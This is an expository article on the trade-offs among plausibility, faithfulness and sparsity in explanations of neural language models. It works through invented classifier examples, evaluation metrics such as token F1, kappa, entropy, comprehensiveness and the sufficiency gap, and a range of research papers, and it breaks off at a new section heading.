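# Trade-offs among plausibility, faithfulness and sparsity in explanations of neural language models

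## What an explanation of a model's output is, and three things asked of it

A language model is a neural network that computes probabilities from input text, either for the next word or, in a text classifier, for each label in a fixed set. An explanation of an output is an account of why the model produced it for a given input. Researchers judge explanations by whether people find them convincing (plausibility), whether they correctly describe what the output depended on (faithfulness) and whether they are short (sparsity). An explanation can do well on one property and badly on another, and a method that improves one sometimes makes another worse.

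Explanations take several forms. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes highlights, which mark parts of the input, from free-text explanations and from chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. Highlights are the easiest to measure, because researchers can count the marked words, compare them with the words a person marked, or delete them and run the model again.

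The definitions in this section use an invented example, a classifier that sorts sentences from film reviews into positive and negative. It gives the sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" a 0.90 probability of being positive. An importance score is a number that estimates how much an input word contributes to this output, so this nine-word sentence has nine scores. (Models split text into tokens, which may be pieces of words, but here each word is one token.) The table shows the scores and two kinds of human data, all invented.

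| Word | Importance score | Model highlight | Human highlight | Reading time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | | | 80 |
| plot | 0 | | | 210 |
| is | 0 | | | 90 |
| thin | 0.125 | | | 230 |
| but | 0.25 | yes | | 120 |
| the | 0 | | | 70 |
| acting | 0.125 | | yes | 240 |
| is | 0 | | | 85 |
| superb | 0.5 | yes | yes | 280 |

The model highlight {but, superb} follows from the scores. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe the usual rule, which is to keep the k words with the highest scores; here k is 2. The researcher chooses k, and a larger k gives a longer explanation from the same scores.

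### How methods assign importance scores

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each word as a vector (a list of numbers) and updates the vectors layer by layer. Each layer mixes a weighted average of the vectors at other positions into each word's vector, and the weights in this average are called attention weights. The weights at the position from which the classifier makes its prediction can be used as importance scores. This takes little computation, but by the upper layers each vector contains information from the whole sentence, so a high weight on the position of "superb" need not mean that the word "superb" mattered. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. In the sentences they inspected, the weights above the third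 layer were almost uniform. The last layer's weights had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with scores they obtained by blanking out one word at a time.

Attention flow, one of two remedies they proposed, treats the layers as a network of pipes in which each attention weight is the capacity of one pipe. (Transformers also copy each vector forward unchanged, so the method first averages the weights with a direct link from each position to itself.) A word's score is the largest flow the network can carry between the final position and that word. A single route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so weights of 0.6 and 0.3 in sequence let 0.3 through. In the last layer of the verb model, the correlation with the blanking scores rose to 0.70. The gain was much smaller on a sentiment classifier, where Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with gradients instead and found correlations of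 0.14 for attention flow and 0.09 for the raw weights, so the method's success on one small model doesn't guarantee success on others. The computation also grows with the fourth power of the number of words, and *AtMan* (2023), a paper on a competing method, rules out attention flow for large language models for that reason.

Gradients measure how much the output would change if a word's vector changed very slightly. The word's score can be the size of the gradient or the product of the gradient and the vector (Gradient×Input), which can also be negative. Integrated Gradients, another variant, averages the gradients along a path from an uninformative baseline input to the real one. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that plain gradients explain the output's sensitivity to small changes rather than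 the output's value. A word could be responsible for most of the 0.90 and still have a small gradient if changing its vector slightly would barely affect the output.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the value of the logit, the raw number from which the model computes the probability. It divides this value backwards through the network, layer by layer, giving each unit a share in proportion to what it contributed in the forward pass. If a unit holds a share of 2 and had received 3 from one input and 1 from another, it passes back 1.5 and 0.5. The shares in each layer add up to the logit, apart from what the model's constant terms absorb, and the shares that reach the input words are their scores. The standard extension to transformers simplifies the model by treating the attention weights as constants, as Arras and colleagues explain, although the model recomputes them for every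 input.

Word-removal methods do not need access to the model's internals. The simplest replaces one word at a time with a placeholder and records the change in the probability. Suppose this method produced the scores in the table. Removing "superb" lowers the probability of positive from 0.90 to 0.60, a change of 0.30. Removing "but" lowers it by 0.15, and removing "acting" lowers it by 0.075. Removing "thin", which counts against a positive label, raises it by 0.075. Dividing the size of each change by the sum of the sizes, 0.60, gives the four scores.

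Removing one word at a time can miss words that matter only in combination. LIME instead makes many copies of the sentence with different words missing, runs the model on all of them and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model's weights are the words' scores. A Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is the average change in the output when a word is added, taken over all combinations of the other words. A nine-word sentence has 256 such combinations for each word, and the number doubles with every further word. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes this exponential growth, and also that LIME's scores, unlike Shapley values, may not add up to the model's output. SHAP, the usual software for Shapley values, estimates them from a sample of combinations. Even so, according to *AtMan*, LIME and SHAP need several hundred thousand runs of the model, which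 is too many for a large model.

These methods can give different scores for the same output because they measure different things. Sun discusses a limitation they share, which is that a single number per word cannot express an interaction between words. If "but" matters in the example, it presumably does so by contrasting "thin" with "superb", and a score of 0.25 does not show that contrast.

### Highlights and gaze data

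Human highlights come from annotators who mark the words that support a label. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) gathers seven datasets of such highlights into one benchmark. The average text length ranges from 16 tokens in a dataset of short sentence pairs to 4,761 in one of medical trial reports. Annotators' instructions differ between datasets, so the highlights record different things. Many annotators mark only enough evidence to justify the label, so for some of the datasets DeYoung and colleagues also collected exhaustive highlights, which mark all the supporting evidence. Otherwise, a model's highlight of valid evidence will be scored as wrong if the annotator stopped before marking that evidence.

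Datasets also differ in who chooses the label. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, used one set of film-review sentences for which about eight annotators per sentence chose the sentiment themselves and then marked their reasons. They used another set for which annotators were given the correct label and only had to support it. For the first set, they discarded annotators who had chosen the wrong label, averaged the remaining marks and applied a threshold of one half to decide which words to keep. A "human highlight" in a results table is often a composite like this and may not match any one person's marks.

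Gaze data are eye-tracking records of how long readers look at each word. In the ZuCo dataset, 12 native speakers of English read 400 film-review sentences for sentiment, 407 Wikipedia sentences to find a relation between the people or things mentioned, and 300 more sentences as ordinary reading. Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022), in *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, added up each reader's fixations on a word and averaged the totals across readers. This gives every word a number, whereas a highlight only divides the words into two groups. Readers in such a study are not trying to explain anything. Whether their gaze is a suitable standard for explanations is a separate question from how to compute the agreement.

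### Measuring plausibility and sparsity

Plausibility is how far an explanation agrees with human judgement. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how convincing the explanation is to people, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) adds that it does not depend on whether the explanation is correct. Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people for ratings, or approximate it by computing the explanation's overlap with human data. These measures can disagree because a reader might accept a highlight that she would not have drawn herself.

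For two highlights the common measure is token F1. Write $M$ for the set of words in the model highlight and $H$ for the human one. Precision is the share of the model's words that the person also marked, recall is the share of the person's words that the model highlight contains, and F1 combines them:

$$P = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M|}, \qquad R = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|H|}, \qquad F1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

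In the example, $M$ is {but, superb} and $H$ is {acting, superb}. They share one word, so precision and recall are both 1/2 and token F1 is 0.5. A related measure, intersection over union (IOU), divides the number of shared words by the number of words in either set, which gives 1/3 here. Papers compute an F1 score from it in different ways, so scores called "IOU F1" are not always comparable. DeYoung and colleagues count a marked span as a match if its IOU with a human span exceeds 0.5, and compute F1 from the matches. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a paper on hate-speech detection, converts the ratio directly with a formula that, for a single text, gives token F1. When one side is a list of scores and the other a highlight, researchers often compute precision and recall at every cut-off in the list and report the area under the precision-recall curve.

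Token F1 rewards luck. If two people each mark k of n words at random, they can expect an F1 of about k/n: 0.22 when each marks two of nine words, 0.44 when each marks four. Brandl and Eberle prefer Cohen's kappa for this reason. It takes the observed share of words on which the two sides agree, $p_o$, and corrects it for the share on which they would agree by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

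The two highlights in the example agree on seven of the nine words, since both include "superb" and both leave out the same six words. $p_o$ is therefore 0.78. Two random highlights of the same sizes would agree on 0.65 of the words on average, so kappa is 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Either number should be compared with the agreement between human annotators, which is not perfect. In the datasets for which DeYoung and colleagues report it, kappa between annotators, or between an annotator and the majority, ranges from 0.62 to 0.85. Brandl and Eberle's three annotators, who marked evidence for and against claims about climate change, reached only 0.36. A kappa of 0.36 between a model's highlights and a person's would therefore be poor on DeYoung and colleagues' datasets, but about as good as agreement between people on the climate claims.

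Gaze data call for a measure that compares two lists of numbers. Brandl and colleagues use Spearman correlation, which replaces the values in each list by their ranks and then computes the ordinary correlation $r$ between the ranks:

$$\rho = r\big(\text{rank}(a),\ \text{rank}(g)\big)$$

Here $a$ is the list of importance scores and $g$ is the list of reading times; tied values share their average rank. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. For the invented numbers in the table, the correlation is 0.76, much higher than the kappa of 0.36 for the same model scores. Much of the correlation comes from the four occurrences of "the" and "is", which have zero importance and short reading times.

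Sparsity is how few words an explanation uses, or how concentrated its importance scores are. For a highlight it is enough to give the share of words kept, which is 2/9 or 22% in the example, for the person and the model both. For scores, one takes their absolute sizes, divides by the total so that they add up to 1, and computes the entropy in bits:

$$E = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the resulting weight of word $i$, and words with zero weight add nothing. Lower entropy means a sparser explanation. Weights of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125 give 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75 bits. Equal weights on all nine words would give log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, the maximum for a sentence of that length. The maximum rises with length (in Brandl and colleagues' data it averages 4.09 bits), so raw entropies from short and long texts do not compare directly. Some software also reports the Gini index,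 familiar from measures of income inequality, which goes the other way. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *EvalxNLP*, offer both, entropy under the name "complexity" and the Gini index as "sparseness".

None of these sparsity figures depends on which words the explanation picks out. A highlight of only the first "The" would be sparser than either highlight in the table.

### Why faithfulness has to be tested for

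Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what the model's output depended on. It has no formula like the ones above because there is nothing to put in the place of $H$, the human highlight. Nobody can supply the model's own reasons as a list of words, since they are not visible in the output and are spread over millions or billions of numbers inside the network. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people should not judge faithfulness, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. They reject human highlights as a standard of faithfulness for the same reason. In the example, a classifier could sensibly have learned that what follows "but" tends to settle the verdict. The model highlight would then be right to include "but", even though the word halves its precision and a reader may find it an odd reason to call a review positive.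 The human highlight would be wrong as an account of the model.

The opposite error is more dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, it misleads the judge on a matter with legal consequences, and the judge has no reason to suspect that it is wrong.

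The remaining option is to treat the explanation as a claim about the model and test it. If the output depended on "but" and "superb", deleting those two words should lower the probability of positive, and keeping only those two should lower it little. Comprehensiveness measures the first drop, and the sufficiency gap measures the second. Such tests measure consequences of faithfulness and rely on assumptions, for instance that the model behaves normally on a sentence with missing words. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of three common tests (comprehensiveness, sufficiency and one based on small changes to the input) can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They attribute these conflicts to the definition of faithfulness, which leaves open exactly what an explanation claims about the model, rather than to measurement error. If they are right, readers need to know which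 test produced a faithfulness score to interpret it.

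## Arguments about whether the three properties must conflict

Even with a perfect test of faithfulness, researchers would still have to decide what to do when the faithful explanation of an output was unconvincing or too long for anyone to read. Whether such cases must occur is partly a question of logic, and a few hypothetical classifiers are enough to answer that part.

### A classifier that reads only the director's name

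A classifier might read only the director's name in a review and output "positive" whenever the name is Keller, because nearly every review of a Keller film in its training data was positive. For the sentence "Keller's new film is superb", the faithful highlight is {Keller's}, but a person justifying the same label would mark {superb}. The two highlights share no words, so the faithful one has a token F1 of 0 and a kappa of −0.25, which is worse than chance. The highlight {superb} has a token F1 of 1 but is unfaithful, because changing "superb" to "dreadful" would not change the output.

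For a classifier that uses only the opinion words, much as a person would, the explanation {superb} is both faithful and a perfect match. The table gives all four combinations.

| Classifier | Highlight | Token F1 | True of the classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the name | Keller's | 0 | yes |
| Reads the name | superb | 1 | no |
| Reads opinion words | Keller's | 0 | no |
| Reads opinion words | superb | 1 | yes |

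Plausibility and faithfulness are independent in the sense that a highlight can score 0 or 1 for plausibility whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the more realistic example of systems that explain a classifier's outputs with a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations. The generator becomes good at writing what a person would say, but this training doesn't guarantee that its text describes the classifier.

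Plausibility and faithfulness are logically independent, but in practice they may well go together, because a model that has learned to use the words people use will have faithful explanations that people find plausible. For one output of one model, however, what the output depended on is fixed. Any change that brings the highlight closer to the human one makes it less faithful for the classifier that reads the name, while the classifier that reads opinion words involves no such trade-off. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) explains more generally that people's prior knowledge is independent of the model, and that the model's actual mechanism may not correspond to that knowledge.

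An agreement score therefore measures the model and the explanation method together. If one pairing of model and method scores 0.3 against human highlights and another scores 0.6, the second model may rely on more of the words people rely on, or the second method may mark those words regardless of what the model does. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (XAI stands for explainable AI), describe this as confusing what a model has learned with what a method presents. Running one faithful method on two models gives a fair comparison of the models, but running two methods on one model doesn't show which method is better, since the higher score may belong to the false highlight, as it does in the table's first two rows. Researchers often compare methods this way nonetheless. Jin and colleagues cite a review of papers from 2014 to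 2020 that proposed explanation methods. Of the 181 that evaluated their method with numbers, 62 used plausibility, the most common of twelve criteria.

Asking people to judge faithfulness directly has the same problem. A judge who sees the sentence, the label and the two highlights would presumably choose {superb} for both classifiers and be wrong about one of them. Jacovi and Goldberg object to human judgement on the grounds that nobody who needs the explanation knows the model well enough to assess it, and that objection applies here. They add that an evaluation has to work for a model's mistakes as well as its correct outputs. Human highlights usually support the correct label, so a faithful explanation of a mistake will often disagree with them.

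Measuring whether people do their jobs better with explanations also doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users perform better because they trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and reject those with odd ones. The highlights help users spot errors but don't reflect how the model reached its answers.

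### What a short explanation leaves out

The cost of sparsity depends on how the model spreads its reliance over the words. Let $p_i$ be the share of the evidence that word $i$ contributes, with the largest share first. The best explanation of $k$ words then omits

$$L_k = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

If ten words each contribute a tenth of the evidence, any two-word explanation omits 80% of it, whereas a one-word explanation omits nothing if that word alone decides the label. The film-review example in the previous section falls between these cases, since its words have shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125 and its two-word highlight omits 25%. The entropies of the shares in the three cases are 3.32, 0 and 1.75 bits, respectively. Low entropy is therefore a sign that a short explanation will do, but only if the scores are faithful.

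This arithmetic assumes that words contribute separately and that their contributions add up. Jacovi and Goldberg find this assumption behind many tests of importance scores and decline to endorse it. It easily fails. For example, suppose a classifier outputs "positive" if it finds at least one word of praise, and a review contains ten. Any one of them is enough to produce the label, so deleting one doesn't change the label. In this case, there is no good way to say what share of the evidence a one-word highlight omits.

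How much faithfulness a short highlight loses also depends on what readers take it to mean. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, list several possibilities, including that the marked words support the decision, that they are sufficient for it, and that they include all the information behind it. In the example of ten equal words, a two-word highlight is accurate if readers think it marks words that support the decision, but not if they think it includes all the information. A note that the two words carry a fifth of the evidence would correct that false impression and add little length, though readers still wouldn't know the other eight words.

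Shortening an explanation can raise or lower its plausibility. If a person marked ten words, a two-word highlight chosen from them has perfect precision but a recall of 0.2, so its token F1 is 0.33. If the person marked only two words and the faithful highlight contains those two and eight others, the F1 is also 0.33, but cutting the highlight to those two would raise it to 1. Only experiments that vary the length can show which situation is common.

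One apparent way to avoid the conflict is to build a model that predicts from only a few words. In a select-predict model, one component (the selector) picks some words, and another (the predictor) sees only those words and outputs the label. The selected words form a short highlight that includes everything the predictor saw. However, these models can be less accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg collected results for three such designs on nine datasets and compared their error rates with those of similar models that read the full text. The increase in error rate ranged from zero, in two cases, to 199%, for one design on a dataset of news topics.

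Such a highlight can also be faithful by the usual standard for these models, yet omit the word that determined the label. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose that "Iran" is strongly associated with negative reviews in the training data, and that the selector has learned to imitate human highlights. The selector can choose a negative label because of "Iran" and then pass only "disappointed" to the predictor, which outputs "negative". The highlight is sparse and plausible, and it counts as faithful because the predictor saw nothing else, but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would reverse the label.

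The review is fictional, so Jacovi and Goldberg looked for signs that real selectors pass on hidden information. They trained a separate network to guess a model's label from only the positions of the highlighted words. On a set of film reviews with two possible labels, where chance is 50%, it guessed correctly 69% of the time for one design and 54% for another. They note that this doesn't prove that the predictors used the positions, but it does show that the information was available to them.

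Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. The model first classifies the full text, the selector then picks words, and a final check confirms that those words alone produce the same label. Accuracy doesn't suffer, because the label comes from the full text. The highlight is offered only as supporting evidence, which is a weaker claim, so it can pass the check while leaving out what a reader most needs. In the review about Iran, "disappointed" would still pass if the model output "negative" for that word alone. Jacovi and Goldberg recognise a similar weakness in a highlight that marks only "nice" in a long product review. The word supports a positive label, but so trivially that a reader learns little from it.

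### Whether plausibility is the wrong goal

In their paper on social attribution, Jacovi and Goldberg go beyond the claim of independence and argue against pursuing plausibility at all. People explain their decisions for several purposes, including persuasion. Someone who uses a model wants to understand its decision and gains nothing from being persuaded that it is right. When the model is wrong, a plausible explanation serves only to persuade, and Jacovi and Goldberg compare adding one to turning an innocent mistake into a lie. They argue that a user who can follow what the model did can decide whether it was reasonable.

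Jin and colleagues want researchers to stop using plausibility to evaluate or optimise explanation methods. In their hypothetical example, a hospital has a model that is right 90% of the time and picks the explanation method with the most plausible output. As a result, doctors accept the model's answer in an extra 5% of cases. Because plausibility, as they define it, does not depend on whether the answer is correct, a tenth of these extra acceptances are mistakes, or 0.5% of all cases.

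This calculation counts only the harm. In 1,000 cases there are 50 extra acceptances, of which 45 are right. A doctor who is right 80% of the time would have got 40 of those 50 right unaided, so the hospital comes out ahead. Jin and colleagues accept that gains of this kind are possible when the model is more accurate than the person, but they prove that the gains have a ceiling. Let $h$ be the doctor's accuracy, $m$ the model's and $a$ the share of answers the doctor accepts. If acceptance has nothing to do with whether the answer is right, the accuracy $t$ of the two together is an average of their separate accuracies:

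$$t = a\,m + (1-a)\,h \le \max(h, m)$$

With $m$ at 0.9 and $h$ at 0.8, the doctor can do better than the model alone only if she accepts its right answers more often than its wrong ones. Suppose she accepts 95% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. In 1,000 cases, she accepts 855 right answers. She rejects 45 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and her own judgement is correct in 36 and 40 of those cases. The total is 931 correct decisions, compared with 900 for the model alone and 800 for the doctor alone.

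The theorem is correct, but it rests on two strong premises. The first is that acceptance of the model's output depends only on how plausible the explanation is. A doctor who relies on the model mainly when she is unsure of her own diagnosis could be more accurate than either she or the model would be alone, even if the explanations are worthless. The second premise, that plausibility doesn't vary with correctness, may fail for a faithful method. When a model errs because it relied on an irrelevant word, a faithful highlight shows that word, and an alert reader will distrust the output.

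Jin and colleagues want to exploit this. They would keep plausibility as an intermediate measurement, to check that explanations look better for right outputs than for wrong ones, and they object to methods whose explanations look good either way. They would test faithfulness first. That order matters because the system with random content words and random punctuation would meet their condition for improving on both doctor and model, even though its explanations are never faithful.

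The case against choosing a method for its plausibility is good, but it is harder to argue that plausibility should never be measured, and Jin and colleagues don't really do so. Many researchers still treat plausibility as a requirement. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, includes it among its own criteria and finds it in most authors' lists of what makes an explanation interpretable. One reason the review gives is that plausible explanations improve acceptance, which is the effect that worries Jacovi and Goldberg.

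### Whether the balance depends on the use

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that the priority in self-explanations should depend on their use. Medicine, law and finance require faithfulness, while education and storytelling can put plausibility first. In their medical example, a model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and cites the white blood cell count and serotonin level, but it actually relied on the number of days since the last appointment, or the day of the week. The doctor finds the explanation medically sound and doesn't look further. In their classroom example, a student asks for the value of 5!. The model may have memorised the answer, and saying so would be faithful but teach the student nothing. The student needs to see the calculation written out as 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120.

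The doctor's case is convincing, but the student's is less so, because the student never asked why the model produced its output. The multiplication explains a fact about factorials, that 5! is 120. It should be judged by whether the mathematics is correct. Plausibility is a poor substitute, since a convincing derivation with an error would harm the student. The multiplication becomes an unfaithful explanation only if someone presents it as an account of how the model got its answer. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), which otherwise leans towards putting plausibility ahead of exhaustive algorithmic detail, draws much the same distinction. It notes that an explanation that makes sense to a user may still misdescribe the model, contain factual errors or fall short of the standards of its field.

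Uses differ in how complete an explanation they require. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation is an approximation that loses some information, so the question should be whether it is faithful enough to be useful in practice. A developer looking for a faulty cue may need all ten words from the earlier example, while someone deciding whether to challenge a decision may need only the most important one. On this view, the use determines how sparse an explanation can be, but does not justify reporting words that the model did not use.

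Agarwal and colleagues also suggest why language models might favour plausibility. The models learn from human-written text, and developers then train them further on people's ratings of their answers. Raters reward an explanation that sounds coherent, but they can't see whether it is true of the model. Agarwal and colleagues offer this as a conjecture, and it is a reasonable one, but they don't test it with an experiment.

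### Explanations that people cannot follow

The remaining argument is that an explanation nobody understands is useless, however faithful it is, so researchers must seek both faithfulness and plausibility. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that usefulness requires intelligibility, which in turn requires plausibility. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls plausibility necessary for every purpose an explanation can have.

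The argument is weakest where it links intelligibility to plausibility. The explanation "This classifier reads only the director's name" is easy to understand but contradicts every human highlight, which is why a developer would value it. Jin and colleagues give the example of an image model that has to tell bees from flies. A highlighted region that doesn't match the features people use can be hard to interpret by itself, but a line of text describing what it shows makes it clear without increasing its overlap with the human explanation. They conclude that plausible features are sufficient for understanding but not necessary.

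Some of the dispute is about what "plausible" means. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) defines plausibility as alignment with the user's understanding of how the model works, which is different from agreement about how to do the task. If "plausible" means only that a reader can make sense of the explanation, then an explanation must be plausible to be useful. But neither token F1 nor a rating of how convincing the explanation sounds measures plausibility in that sense.

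A more careful version of the argument is still defensible. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but that a faithful one may still be too technical to act on. They suggest that a language model could rewrite a faithful technical explanation in plain words, with checks for omissions and invented causes. On this view, an explanation must first be faithful, and presenting it clearly is a separate task. They also point out that plausibility depends on the reader. Technical vocabulary may convince a layperson even when a doctor would notice that the reasoning is bad, so anyone asking for explanations that maximise both faithfulness and plausibility needs to specify whose judgement of plausibility counts.

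There is also a practical reason to put faithfulness first. *Sensible AI* (2022) draws on research into how people make sense of events and argues that they settle for a plausible account without looking for an accurate one. Its example is a radiologist who is shown a heat-map of a scan and might not realize that the model relies on a spurious correlation. Users would therefore be unlikely to complain about an explanation that gained plausibility but lost faithfulness. The same habit is also an argument for plausibility, since people may pass over a true explanation that seems odd in favor of a more familiar one.

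For the classifier that relies on the director's name, no explanation method can produce a highlight that is both faithful and plausible. That would require retraining the classifier to use the opinion words, and several of the experiments with human data take a similar approach.

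## Tests that remove words or keep only some of them

A developer who suspects that a classifier relies only on the director's name can delete the name and run the classifier again. Most numerical tests of faithfulness are versions of this check. Free-text explanations usually don't identify particular words to delete, so researchers test them in other ways.

### Comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap

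Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its original label when it reads the text $x$, and let $M$ be a highlight. DeYoung and colleagues run the model twice more, once on the text without the highlighted words (written $x \setminus M$) and once on the highlighted words alone:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus M), \qquad \text{sufficiency gap} = f(x) - f(M)$$

A good highlight has a high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency gap. Either score can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness means that removing the highlighted words made the model more confident in its output, which would be unexpected if those words were the reason for it.

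The table continues the example of "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", which the invented classifier rates as positive with probability 0.90.

| Highlight | Probability without these words | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only these words | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model: but, superb | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Human: acting, superb | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

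The model highlight has the better comprehensiveness and the human highlight has the better sufficiency gap. Shanklin and colleagues proved that such conflicts are possible. In the full sentence, "but" reduces the weight the classifier gives to "thin", so deleting "but" greatly lowers the probability of the predicted label. When "but" stands next to "superb" with nothing before it, it no longer marks a contrast, whereas "acting superb" reads like a very short favourable review. Comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction depends on the highlighted words in the full sentence, while the sufficiency gap measures how well those words support the prediction as a different, much shorter input.

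Real results conflict in the same way. DeYoung and colleagues tested three kinds of importance score on e-SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Attention weights had a comprehensiveness of 0.105, slightly better than the 0.081 for random scores, but their sufficiency gap was 0.583, worse than the 0.487 for random scores.

LIME had the best comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. On film reviews it reached 0.187, compared with 0.142 for gradients, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. But LIME works by deleting words, so it has an advantage in a test that does the same.

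### Cues that can replace each other

Both scores have blind spots, which are easiest to see in a classifier with a known rule. Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 if a review contains "great" or "liked", and 0.50 otherwise. Its input is "The movie is great. I really liked it."

| Highlight | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|
| movie | 0 | 0.45 |
| great | 0 | 0 |
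| great, liked | 0.45 | 0 |

Removing "great" doesn't change the classifier's output, because "liked" is still there. Comprehensiveness is therefore the same for "great" as for "movie", a word the classifier ignores. The sufficiency gap differs between those two words, but it is the same for "great" alone as for the complete answer, "great" and "liked". If a classifier needs both cues, removing either word produces the full drop, so comprehensiveness is the same for a highlight with one cue as for a highlight with both, while the sufficiency gap differs. This is a good reason to report both scores.

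### Highlights of several lengths and input reduction

A long highlight has an unfair advantage in these tests. A highlight of the whole text has a sufficiency gap of 0, and removing it takes away everything the model could have used. To compare methods at equal length, DeYoung and colleagues convert importance scores into a highlight with as many words as people marked on average in that dataset. They also propose averaging over several lengths:

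$$\frac{1}{|B|+1} \sum_{k=0}^{|B|} \big( f(x) - f(x \setminus M_k) \big)$$

Here $M_1$ to $M_5$ contain the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words by importance, so $|B|$ is 5, and the term for $k = 0$ removes nothing. The sufficiency gap is averaged in the same way. Papers often call both averages AOPC, for "area over the perturbation curve".

In a film review of average length for the dataset (774 tokens), the top 1% is about eight words. In the nine-word example, rounding up gives one word for each of the first three lengths, then two and five words. If the drops for one, two and five words are 0.30, 0.55 and 0.40, the average is (3 × 0.30 + 0.55 + 0.40) / 6 = 0.31. The one-word drop is counted three times and contributes about half of the sum, so on short texts the average depends largely on which word a method ranks first.

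Input reduction removes words in order of importance, or adds them to an empty text in that order, and tracks the model's output at each step. The order can come from importance scores or any other ranking of words, such as one based on reading times. The probabilities below are invented for the example.

| Next word in the order | Probability after removing the words so far | Probability with only the words so far |
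|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| superb | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| but | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| acting | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| thin | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| the other five words | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Removing "thin" raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.50 because the word counted against the positive label. The importance scores in this example record only the size of each word's effect, so the removal order mixes words that support the label with words that oppose it. Methods that keep the sign of the effect can remove the supporting words first and so produce a larger drop in probability.

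Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, used input reduction, which deletes the least important word, recomputes the scores and repeats this for as long as the model's answer stays the same. The words that remain are not always the ones a reader would expect to matter most. In one case, given a paragraph about Nikola Tesla, the model correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. After input reduction left only the word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

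Feng and colleagues deleted words from models' inputs while keeping the models' answers the same. They shortened the question in two tasks, one about paragraphs and one about images, and one of the sentences in a third task that used sentence pairs. The shortest inputs that preserved the answer averaged 2.3, 2.3 and 1.5 words, respectively. People could do little with many of them. On the paragraph questions, crowd workers' score fell from 81 to 32, although the models' answers were unchanged. When workers had to choose between a reduced input and one of the same length with words deleted at random, they split almost evenly.

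"Did" is an excellent explanation by the sufficiency gap, which is 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, better than the full question's gap of 0. As a single word, it is also as sparse as an explanation can be, but it is completely implausible. Whether this example shows plausibility conflicting with faithfulness and sparsity depends on whether "did" is faithful.

The model may have hardly used the question and instead picked the likeliest answer from the paragraph. Another example from Feng and colleagues supports this reading. A paragraph says where each of two football teams practised before the Super Bowl, and a question asks about the Broncos. The gradient scores ranked "Broncos" as the least important word in the question. Without it, nobody could tell which team the question was about, yet the model kept its answer and its confidence stayed around 0.9. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model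 rather than the scores. An explanation that omitted "Broncos" would have been faithful to the model but implausible to a reader.

The other possibility is that the model's output on a one-word question reveals little about how it handles real questions, because it never saw one-word questions in training. Feng and colleagues also favour an account of this kind, arguing that neural networks tend to be overconfident, especially on inputs unlike their training data. When they trained the models further to be unsure about reduced inputs, accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changed, but the models needed more of the question to keep their answer. The average length of the reduced paragraph questions rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words. A removal test can't distinguish between the two possibilities if it uses inputs that the model never learned to handle.

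### Inputs unlike the training data

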